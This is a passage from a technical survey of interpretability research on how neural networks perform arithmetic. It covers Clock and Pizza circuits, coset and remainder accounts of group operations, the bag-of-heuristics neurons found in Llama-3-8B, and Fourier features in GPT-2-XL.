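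The researchers then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention became more ordinary, the networks shifted from Pizza to Clock, though wider networks shifted only when attention was closer to ordinary. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the MLP layer more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they used one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

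Many networks fitted neither description. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task placed numbers on circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which they did not explain.

Researchers still use distance irrelevance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values from 0.976 to 0.990 for networks trained to add modulo 31 with several different learning rules, which places them all firmly on the Clock side.

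But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks contain the same circuit. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, before ReLU, in one network of each kind published by Zhong and colleagues. If attention in the Clock network had already added the angles, the inputs to neurons of one frequency should lie on a circle, with one point for each sum. In both networks the inputs instead filled a disc, as averages of pairs of points on a circle do, and two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of their variance. The researchers conclude that training doesn't naturally produce the Clock circuit as Zhong and colleagues describe it.

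The results from the modulo-113 transformer partly support them. Its attention gave the neurons products of waves at only two of the five frequencies, so they had to work from sums of waves at the other three. Still, averaging at the input doesn't explain why the two published networks differ so much in their final scores.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The account so far also doesn't explain how a layer of 512 neurons doubles an angle. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every pair of inputs and saw from the outputs that it does. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that this explains nothing about the layer, because the description is as long as a list of the layer's outputs. The earlier researchers had found a rule for the rest of the network, but their account of the MLP layer was in effect a lookup table.

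Yip and colleagues studied networks with fixed attention. Each neuron has one main frequency and a phase φ, which sets where its input wave peaks. Its effect on the scores is also a wave, and the phase of that wave is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving out the factor for the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is the same for every neuron of that frequency, a neuron adds this to the score for *c*, multiplied by a weight of its own:

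$$\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\varphi)$$

The neurons' phases are spread around the circle, so adding up many such terms is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The formula gives its height and the neuron's weight gives its width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with a known value:

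$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score the network must compute, so the doubling is exact in this limit. A real network only approximates the limit. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by an average of 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency.

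The formula also let them prove a limit on the error without running the network on every pair, but this limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent. They say they don't fully understand how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. The phases aren't evenly spaced. At one frequency, the gaps between neighbours vary about as much as they would if the phases were random. Wang and colleagues prove that in their version, which has random phases, the probability that the network picks the right sum tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

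The pattern isn't universal, even among networks that differ only in their random seed. Yip and colleagues trained 151 such networks, and in 100 of them every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Another 27 networks had fewer than ten neurons that didn't match.

They also found that the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the final scores, compared with 86 per cent for the Pizza formula, although these networks had fixed attention. This is because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(*w*ₖ(*a*−*b*)) cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*−*c*)) to the score. When the two numbers are nearly opposite, this term supports the right answer where the main term is weak. When they are equal, it lowers a score that is already high. It therefore reduces the dependence on *a* − *b* that is supposed to identify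 a Pizza network.

Zhong and colleagues noticed the extra circles but thought they contributed little to the predictions. In their comparison, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula 75 per cent. However, they kept only one circle at a time, which removes the correction. So a network can average its inputs and still produce scores like those of the Clock algorithm. This may partly explain why the published Clock network produces such scores.

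### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks that involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. Bracketing doesn't affect the result, one element leaves every other unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours of a clock form a group under addition. The six ways of rearranging three cards, A, B and C, also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Order matters in this group. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, but swapping the last two first gives CAB.

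Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on seven groups, including the 120 rearrangements of five items. They proposed that all the networks use one algorithm based on representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and multiplies the product by the inverse matrix of each candidate *c*. Each candidate's score is the sum of the resulting matrix's diagonal, which is largest for the right candidate because the result is the identity matrix. For a clock, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

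In a network trained on rearrangements of five items, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product matrices of the more important representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing uniformly.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to cosets, and no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a simple check on whether a rearrangement amounts to an odd or even number of swaps.

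A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. Of the six card arrangements, the two that leave C in third place, ABC and BAC, form a subgroup. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset. This subgroup has three cosets, one for each position of C: {ABC, BAC}, {ACB, BCA} and {CAB, CBA}.

Two neurons can detect whether C ends up first after two shuffles of three cards. The first shuffle moves C to some place, and the second moves the card in some place to the front, so C ends up first exactly when those two places are the same. If the three places have the values 2, 0 and −2, the neurons can check this by addition. The value of the place where the first shuffle puts C, minus the value of the place from which the second takes its front card, is 0 only if the places match. One neuron fires when this difference is positive and the other when it is negative,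 so if neither fires, C is in front. For five items, 25 such checks, one for each item in each place, identify the rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks trained with five items. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0. Reversing both signs did no harm, as the theory predicts, because a sum of 0 stays 0. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron replace two, reduced the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. They also prove that counting shared cosets can produce scores that correlate with the matrix scores, so much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts.

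Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the matrix and coset descriptions. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled A, B and C, every rearrangement of the letters is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a matrix can describe. Cosets group these rearrangements by where they send a given corner. In the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, the weights contain a finite set of vectors like these corners, and the matrices only permute them.

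To check the explanation, they turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program runs three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on five items. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55 per cent, so the explanation may leave out something that those networks do. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

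### Coarse remainders that single out a number

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock, Pizza and coset circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

The sum 60 + 50 modulo 91 is 19. Because 91 is 7 × 13, two smaller sums are enough to find this answer. Modulo 7, the inputs are 4 and 1, so the answer leaves a remainder of 5. Modulo 13, they are 8 and 11, which add up to 19, so the answer leaves a remainder of 6. Of the numbers from 0 to 90, thirteen leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, and seven leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 13. Only 19 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, and the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that the two lists share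 exactly one number whenever the divisors have no common factor greater than 1.

A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors, so the exact method can't be used. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring marks on the dial of one frequency. At frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45, followed by 21 and 53. All five numbers leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, and the pattern breaks only where the numbers wrap round at 113. The dial therefore gives an approximate remainder, which is also coarse because a wave is positive on about half the marks. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, so adding their scores separates 37 from these neighbours.

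The abstract algorithm is to pick a few frequencies at random, build neurons that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and add up their effects. The researchers prove how many frequencies are enough. Let *n* be the modulus and *m* the number of frequencies, all equally weighted, so that the right answer scores *m*. It leads every wrong answer by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

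$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For a modulus of 113, six frequencies give a 95 per cent probability that the second-highest score is at least 10 per cent below the top score. A modulus a hundred times larger needs only ten frequencies, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

The tests covered networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and many training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. In most settings, the researchers could replace the inputs to the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed waves in *a* + *b* as well as separate waves in *a* and *b*. Networks that add modulo 66 used frequencies that divide 66, and so give exact cosets, more often than others.

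McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors, but they often found only one exact frequency among several inexact ones, and they loosened the definition of a coset to fit. Any wave is positive on a run of neighbouring marks, so much of the evidence for approximate cosets shows only that neurons compute waves. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned number vectors use about *n*/2 frequencies instead of a few, and the researchers don't know why adding a layer or learned vectors changes this. They tested only modular addition. They rely on Stander and colleagues for rearrangements, and they conjecture that the result extends to all groups.

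### What the networks have in common

The weights vary too much between networks to be well described as "one clean algorithm". Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture and task can learn different representations, and different numbers of them, when only the random seed changes. Architecture also affects how a network combines its inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network given its two number vectors side by side, rather than added together, keeps the two positions separate in four dimensions instead of merging them into a disc.

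The phrase suits a family of networks much better. In most of the small networks that add by representing numbers on circles, each neuron works mainly at one frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for a wider class of addition tasks. These regularities are specific enough for Yip and colleagues to calculate what an MLP layer will do and how far its output can deviate from that. The approximate remainder account covers more networks but predicts less about each one, since it fits Clock and Pizza equally well and doesn't specify how many neurons a frequency needs. It's unclear whether even this account covers the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found numbers arranged on lines and other curves.

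Within the family, the networks approximate an exact formula. They can still answer correctly for every pair, because the last step keeps only the highest score, and an error of a few per cent doesn't change which score is highest if the right answer leads by more than that. These networks therefore meet the definition of an algorithm on their small domains, although they do so by adding up many neurons that each predict the sum poorly.

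## How many narrow rules produce an answer in Llama-3-8B

The small networks that add on a circle learn only one task. A language model learns to predict text that only sometimes contains arithmetic, so it may end up with a different method. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that Llama-3-8B answers prompts such as "226 - 68 =" with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a rule that covers only part of arithmetic, and their effects add up to produce the answer.

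They studied four models: Llama-3-8B, the larger Llama-3-70B, and two older models with six to seven billion weights, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. None had received extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt joined two whole numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four operators, and the researchers kept only prompts whose answer is a single token. This excludes negative results and results above 1,000 in the Llama models or 520 in the other two. Division means whole-number division, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Accuracy on these prompts varied widely:

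| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

About half of the division prompts have the answer 0, which explains why the two older models look better at division than at any other operation. The researchers searched for circuits using only prompts that the model answers correctly. Llama-3-8B answers most of the prompts correctly, but Pythia-6.9B gets only one in 25 subtraction prompts right.

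### Bringing the two numbers together

The first MLP layer acts on each token before the circuit combines any of them, and its neurons add facts about single numbers to the residual stream. One neuron fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. In the running example, 226 should activate the second neuron and 68 the third. Only a few neurons in this layer matter, since faithfulness stayed high when Nikankin and colleagues kept only the most influential 1 per cent.

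Attention heads then copy the operands and the operator to the last position. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needs 20, and its circuit is still the least faithful, at 0.90 compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the others. All four operations share three heads. One in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second operand and one in layer 16 copies the first.

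The network could in principle do some of the subtraction before this copying, because attention lets the position of 68 receive information about 226. The researchers tested this by blocking the attention that brings information from earlier tokens to the positions these three heads copy from, and the circuit performed as well as before. The head in layer 15 therefore needs to deliver only information about 68, and the circuit can combine the two numbers at the last position. This fits the linear probe results, since the probes could extract the answer only at that position.

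The MLP neurons in the 16 layers from layer 16 onwards do the rest of the computation. The researchers patched these neurons one at a time and found that few had a large effect. When they kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5 per cent, and replaced the others with their average activations, the circuit remained highly faithful. That makes 3,200 important neurons for each operator.

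On average, the neurons shared by two operators' sets make up 54 per cent of all the neurons in the two sets combined. If each set has 3,200 neurons, about 2,240 are shared, or 70 per cent of each set. Two operations therefore typically use many of the same neurons, although a neuron may follow a different rule in each. Nikankin and colleagues nevertheless consider the 54 per cent figure fairly low and treat each operator as having its own circuit.

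### Five kinds of rule

To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers measured its activation for every pair of operands and drew the results as a square map, with one operand along each side. In subtraction, a neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180 shows up as a diagonal band, because the difference between the operands stays the same along a diagonal. A neuron that fires when the second operand ends in 8 shows up as evenly spaced stripes. From maps like these, they identified five types of heuristic by eye:

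| Type | The neuron responds when | Example from Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | subtractions with results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
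| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | subtractions of a number from itself |
| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Every type of rule except identical operands comes in many versions. Range rules cover spans of 10, 30, 50 or 100, except in division, where the spans are 2, 10 or 100. Remainder rules use the remainder after division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15. The researchers count the remainder after division by 10 as a digit pattern, because it is the number's last digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report finding periodic number codes in three mid-sized language models, and remainder rules might be easy to build on such codes.

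Some of the rules are mathematically valid. One multiplication neuron in layer 30 fires when either operand is a multiple of 13. The ten numbers whose scores it raises most, including 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13. A product is divisible by 13 whenever one of its factors is, so the rule is always consistent with the right answer, but it leaves many candidates.

Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic direct if the neuron responds to a combination of both operands and raises the scores of results that fit, as the layer 24 neuron for results from 150 to 180 does. An indirect heuristic depends on a single operand, and the neuron's output mostly provides information for later layers. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to small operands in addition, but it raises the score of 922 most. No two numbers up to 300 add up to 922, so the neuron can hardly help by promoting answers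 directly.

Indirect heuristics also fit the image of a bag less well, because a neuron that supplies information to another has to be in an earlier layer, whereas direct contributions to a logit can be added in any order.

### Matching neurons to rules

With thousands of neurons to classify, the researchers wrote a procedure that compares each neuron with each heuristic. For subtraction results from 150 to 180, it works like this:

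1. Measure the neuron's activation on all 45,451 subtractions that have operands from 0 to 300 and no negative result.
2. Use the logit lens to find how much the neuron's output vector raises the score of each number. For each prompt, multiply the activation by the figure for the correct answer. This gives the neuron's support for the correct answer.
3. Count the prompts that fit the heuristic. There are 4,216 with a result from 150 to 180. Then take the 4,216 prompts on which the neuron's support is greatest.
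4. Find how many prompts are on both lists and divide by 4,216. If the score is at least 0.6, which takes 2,530 shared prompts, the neuron gets the label.

For an indirect heuristic, the procedure skips step 2 and ranks the prompts by activation alone. In symbols, with *P* for the set of prompts that fit heuristic *H* and *T* for the neuron's top *k* prompts, the score is

$$\text{score}(H)=\frac{|P_H\cap T_k|}{k},\qquad k=|P_H|$$

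The procedure found at least one label for 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, or roughly 2,900. The researchers looked at unlabelled neurons and found no clear pattern in them.

Many neurons have several labels. For example, an addition neuron in layer 31 most strongly raises the scores of 254, 255, 253 and 256. Its labels include results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300 and results with a 5 in the tens place. All three are rough descriptions of a neuron that supports numbers in the 250s. The labels therefore outnumber the distinct things the neurons do.

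No independent record exists of what each neuron does, so the researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 by inspecting matches themselves. A lower threshold produced more false matches, and a higher one missed more real ones. But the same threshold is much stricter for some heuristics than for others. A neuron whose activity had no pattern would score about 0.09 for results from 150 to 180, because 9 per cent of the subtractions have such results, so a score of 0.6 for that range is a strong match. The same neuron would score about 0.56 for results from 0 to 100, because 56 per cent of the subtractions have such results, and a slight preference for small results would be enough to reach the threshold. The 91 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how many of the neurons follow a sharp rule.

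### How the rules settle on 158

Put most simply, the rules work together like a series of filters. For 226 − 68, a rule that the result is between 150 and 180, inclusive, leaves 31 candidates. A rule that the result ends in 8 narrows these to 158, 168 and 178. A rule that the result has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 eliminates 168 and 178, which have remainders of 0 and 1, leaving only 158. The range rule belongs to a real neuron, and the other two are invented for illustration.

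Nikankin and colleagues claim something different. No neuron rules anything out. Each one adds a little to the scores of many numbers, and the model's answer is the number with the highest total. Suppose the range rule adds 2 points, the last-digit rule 1.5 and the remainder rule 1:

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
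| 168 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 178 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 152 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 128 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The answer is the same, but a sum can tolerate some mistakes that would make a filter fail. Suppose another neuron, which should respond to results from 160 to 190, fires slightly by mistake. As a filter, it would remove 158, and no candidate would pass all four rules. In a sum, it might add 0.5 to the scores of 168 and 178, raising them to 4, but 158 would still have the highest score. If it added 1.5 instead, both would overtake 158 and the model would give a wrong answer.

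The account therefore predicts that many small positive contributions make up most of the lead of the correct answer.

The range rule helps with 4,216 subtractions, while a lookup-table entry would help with one. But the rule isn't a complete method, because it doesn't distinguish 158 from 159. Nikankin and colleagues therefore describe the bag of heuristics as a combination of many memorized rules. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a talk that covers this study, Belinkov (2025) places the method "kind of in between" memorization and generalization, and suggests that something similar may be true of language models beyond arithmetic.

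Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Their best guess was that it works out the state of the board with many independent rules, each tied to a few squares, but they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

### Removing the rules

If the labels describe what neurons do, they should predict which prompts fail when the neurons stop working. The researchers tested this in two ways.

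The first experiment tested one heuristic at a time, such as "the first operand is even", by setting the activation of every neuron with that label to zero. The model then answered 100 prompts that fit the heuristic, such as 226 − 68 in this example, and 100 that didn't. On prompts that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent. For most heuristics, it fell less on the other prompts.

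The model still answered about two thirds of the affected prompts correctly, and Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that some neurons respond to only part of the prompts their label covers, so removing them doesn't impair performance on the rest. The second is that several kinds of heuristic support each answer, and those that remain are often enough. The bag-of-heuristics account predicts this second effect. If the model used a lookup table instead, there would be no reason to expect the lost answers to share an arithmetical property.

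In the second experiment, the researchers used each prompt's operands and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply. They then silenced the neurons that best matched those heuristics and checked whether the answer changed. For comparison, they silenced the same number of neurons whose labels didn't apply to the prompt. Silencing the matching neurons hurt performance much more in all four models, and the effect was clearer in the Llama models than in the two older ones.

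These results show that someone who knows only the operands and the answer can use the labels to predict which neurons the model will need. This also makes the low threshold for broad categories less worrying, since labels with little connection to the neurons' behaviour wouldn't predict the damage so well.

Neither experiment shows that the rules are independent. A group of neurons could carry out a single procedure together, with each neuron covering some of the possible results. Removing the neurons for results from 150 to 180 would then cause errors on the same prompts as if the rules were independent. The experiments locate the neurons behind an answer much better than they show how those neurons came to fire on the right prompts.

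### Why some answers are wrong

Llama-3-8B gets 3 per cent of the additions and 16 per cent of the multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues contrast this with a true algorithm and consider two possible causes of the errors. The model might have too few rules for some prompts. Or it might have enough rules, but the neurons either don't fire when they should or add too little to the score of the correct answer.

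The researchers compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the prompts it got wrong, which is evidence against a shortage of rules causing the errors. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons contributed to the logit of the correct answer. The total was slightly lower for the prompts that the model got wrong. They conclude that the model makes mistakes mainly because these neurons contribute too little to the correct answer's logit.

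The evidence for this is thin. The difference was small, and there were only 100 prompts. The comparison also measured only support for the correct answer, but the model's choice depends on that answer's lead over the best wrong one. In the illustration, the model fails when a stray neuron adds 1.5 to 168 and 178, although 158 keeps all of its 4.5 points, so counting support only for 158 would miss the error. The study doesn't explain why wrong answers should have more matching neurons.

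### How the rules develop during training

The transformer that adds modulo 113 first memorized its training pairs and later replaced the stored answers with a rule. A language model might go through a similar change, in which its heuristics replace an earlier method or exist alongside one. To check, Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, because copies saved during its training are public. They used 13 copies, from step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered the model's arithmetic good enough to study, to the final step, 143,000.

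Among the neurons that had a label at the end of training, the share that already had the same label grew steadily during training, with no sudden jump like the one in the small network's test accuracy.

Earlier copies also contained heuristic neurons that had lost their labels by the end. To measure how much these neurons mattered, the researchers compared the faithfulness of each copy's full set of heuristic neurons with that of only the neurons that would keep their labels. The lasting neurons accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution. The others became less important as the final set formed.

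Nikankin and colleagues repeated the removal experiment at each step, using 50 correctly answered prompts per operator. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer, about 450 in all, brought accuracy close to zero at every step. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less harm. On the project's web page, they say this makes a separate algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. It showed that correct answers depended on the heuristic neurons at every step examined, but not what happened in the first 23,000 training steps. Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic, answering only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions correctly even at the end of training. Llama-3-8B answers nearly all of them correctly, and it may have developed differently.

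### The same sums in code and words

All of these experiments used arithmetic problems written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons when the problem appears in Python code or in a word problem. The form affects accuracy, as Llama-3-8B solved 75.4 per cent of their multiplications in symbols, 96.9 per cent in code and 65.3 per cent in words. Two smaller Llama models gave similar results.

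For each form, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer, then looked for neurons near the top of all three lists. The proportion of shared neurons was highest when they took the top 50 to 100 in each layer, and fell with longer lists. This suggests that the forms share a core of important neurons, while the less important ones tend to be specific to one form.

The researchers then tested whether the model depends on the shared neurons. They kept these neurons and replaced the activations of the other MLP neurons in the later layers with their averages, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when they drew the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 in each layer. Faithfulness recovered more gradually for multiplication and division. Removing only the shared neurons quickly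 reduced faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

One experiment used arithmetic problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, such as a subtraction it got right in code but wrong in symbols. The researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one, leaving everything else unchanged. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

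Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The experiment shows that the same neurons can deliver the answer in all three forms. But in a successful run, these neurons are already writing the correct answer into the residual stream, so copying their activity may just transfer the finished answer. That would correct the output even if the failed run had gone wrong much earlier, for example when extracting the numbers from a word problem. The high recovery rate is therefore weak evidence about how the successful run worked out its answer.

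They also labelled the shared neurons separately for each form, using Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure, and grouped the labels into families, such as result ranges or operand remainders. A neuron that follows the same rule in every form should get the same families each time. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three forms, with 53.9 per cent for addition and between 20 and 25 per cent for the other operations.

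If a neuron has two families in one form and three in another, that does not count as exact agreement, even if the forms share two families. The researchers therefore also measured the Jaccard similarity, the number of families two forms share divided by the number that appear in either. A neuron with the families "result range" and "digit pattern of the result" in symbols, but only "result range" in code, would score 0.5. The average over pairs of forms was 0.75.

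Some of this similarity would arise by chance, because certain families are very common. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, exact agreement fell to between 0.9 and 5.2 per cent, far below the real figures. But for multiplication, the shuffled labels still had an average similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the real ones. The labels are clearly more consistent than chance, but many neurons seem either to respond somewhat differently when the form changes or to lie so close to the 0.6 threshold that small changes add or remove a label.

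Naganna and colleagues found 784 shared neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B, but only 594 had a label. For division, only 424 of 768 did. Nearly 80 per cent of the labels for addition written in symbols describe the result rather than the operands, so these neurons may be responding to a result that an earlier computation has already partly worked out.

### Human categories and whole-number tokens

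Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the categories themselves, by looking at maps of activations, naming the patterns they recognised and searching for more of the same. Unlabelled neurons may follow rules that nobody has thought of, and the existing labels may only approximate what neurons respond to. For example, one subtraction neuron in layer 29 is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers whose scores it raises most, which include 192, 384, 96 and 336, are all divisible by 16. The procedure also tests only a limited set of ranges, so it gives a neuron that fires for operands from 105 to 205 the label "100 to 200".

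Their other main reservation is that all four models receive a number such as 226 as a single token. Column subtraction needs the separate digits, so a model that reads 2, 2 and 6 as three tokens might have learned something closer to the school method. The researchers say a similar analysis of such a model could lead to different conclusions.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) sorted MLP neurons by the position of the digit they affect, instead of by ranges and remainders. To find neurons for the tens digit, for instance, it used the Fisher score, which is high when a neuron's activity differs a lot between groups of prompts but little within each group. It found separate groups of neurons for different digit positions, and intervening on one group could selectively change one digit of the answer. This worked in models that read several digits as one token, including Llama-3-8B, and in models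 that split numbers into tokens differently.

Whole-number tokens therefore don't prevent a model from handling digits separately. The result also shows that more than one set of human categories can predict the effects of intervening on neurons. A neuron that supports results ending in 8 fits both schemes, but one that supports results from 150 to 180 fits the digit scheme less neatly because its range covers four tens digits.

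Belinkov says that interpretability research has dealt mostly with simple tasks and small models. This study covers single operations on two numbers up to 300, computed in one forward pass, and even there about 9 per cent of the important neurons have no description.

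## Periodic number codes in pretrained language models

Researchers have found periodic codes for numbers in many language models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, in both of which Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons. It isn't surprising that the transformer that adds modulo 113 placed numbers on circles, since its task wraps round. Periodic codes are less expected in language models, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap round and the models have to learn it from general text.

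In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) traced how one model uses such a code to add. They started with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, already trained on general text. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to add two numbers up to 260 in phrasings such as "Put together 15 and 93". The fine-tuned model correctly answered 99.74 per cent of the sums held out of training.

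### From roughly 108 to exactly 108

Zhou and colleagues began by applying the logit lens to every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number was rarely the right answer but often within 10 of it. Later layers corrected the remaining error. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence against retrieval, because a layer that fetched a stored answer would produce it in one step.

They then looked at what each layer adds to the scores. For 15 + 93, some layers raise the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raise the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP at layer 33 raises the scores of even numbers, and attention at layer 40 raises the scores of numbers that leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. The researchers broke the scores down into waves and found a few prominent short periods, near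 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP layers also produced strong waves with long periods, the longest of which, 520, spans the whole range of numbers.

A simplified version shows why the model benefits from both. Suppose it adds five waves of equal height that all peak at 108:

| Period | 108 (correct) | 109 | 118 | 208 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.809 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.309 | 1 | 1 |
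| 2.5 | 1 | −0.809 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 5 | 0.31 | 4.99 | 4.35 |

The long wave is so flat at the top that its values at 108 and 109 are nearly the same. The short waves easily separate those two numbers but have the same values at 108, 118 and 208, so the long wave only has to be accurate enough to rule out answers 10 or more away. The real model uses several long-period waves for this.

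Zhou and colleagues tested this division of labour with filters. A filter changes a layer's output as little as possible while removing its direct effect on the number scores at the chosen periods. They put the boundary between long and short at a period of about 10 and measured accuracy on the sums:

| Periods removed | From attention and MLP layers | From attention only | From MLP layers only |
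|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The errors were the kind expected from removing these waves. With the long-period waves removed from the MLP layers, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 and still got the last digit right. With the short-period waves removed from attention, it missed by less than 6.

The researchers conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly determine its remainders. The first claim is well supported, but the second is a matter of degree. Removing short periods from both kinds of layer lowers accuracy by 73 percentage points, while removing them from only one kind lowers it by 21 or 2 points, depending on the kind. Each kind can evidently compensate for much of what the other loses.

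Fine-tuning might have created this method, so the researchers also tested GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning. They gave each model four worked examples in the prompt and found similar waves in the last 15 layers. They couldn't look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for waves, because a pupil who adds in columns and gets only the tens digit wrong is also off by a multiple of 10.

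### Where the waves come from

GPT-2-XL learned its waves during pretraining, before it saw the addition exercises. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on those exercises from random starting weights, it developed no prominent short-period waves and reached 94.44 per cent accuracy. All of its answers were within 2 of the right one, as you'd expect from a network that only estimates size.

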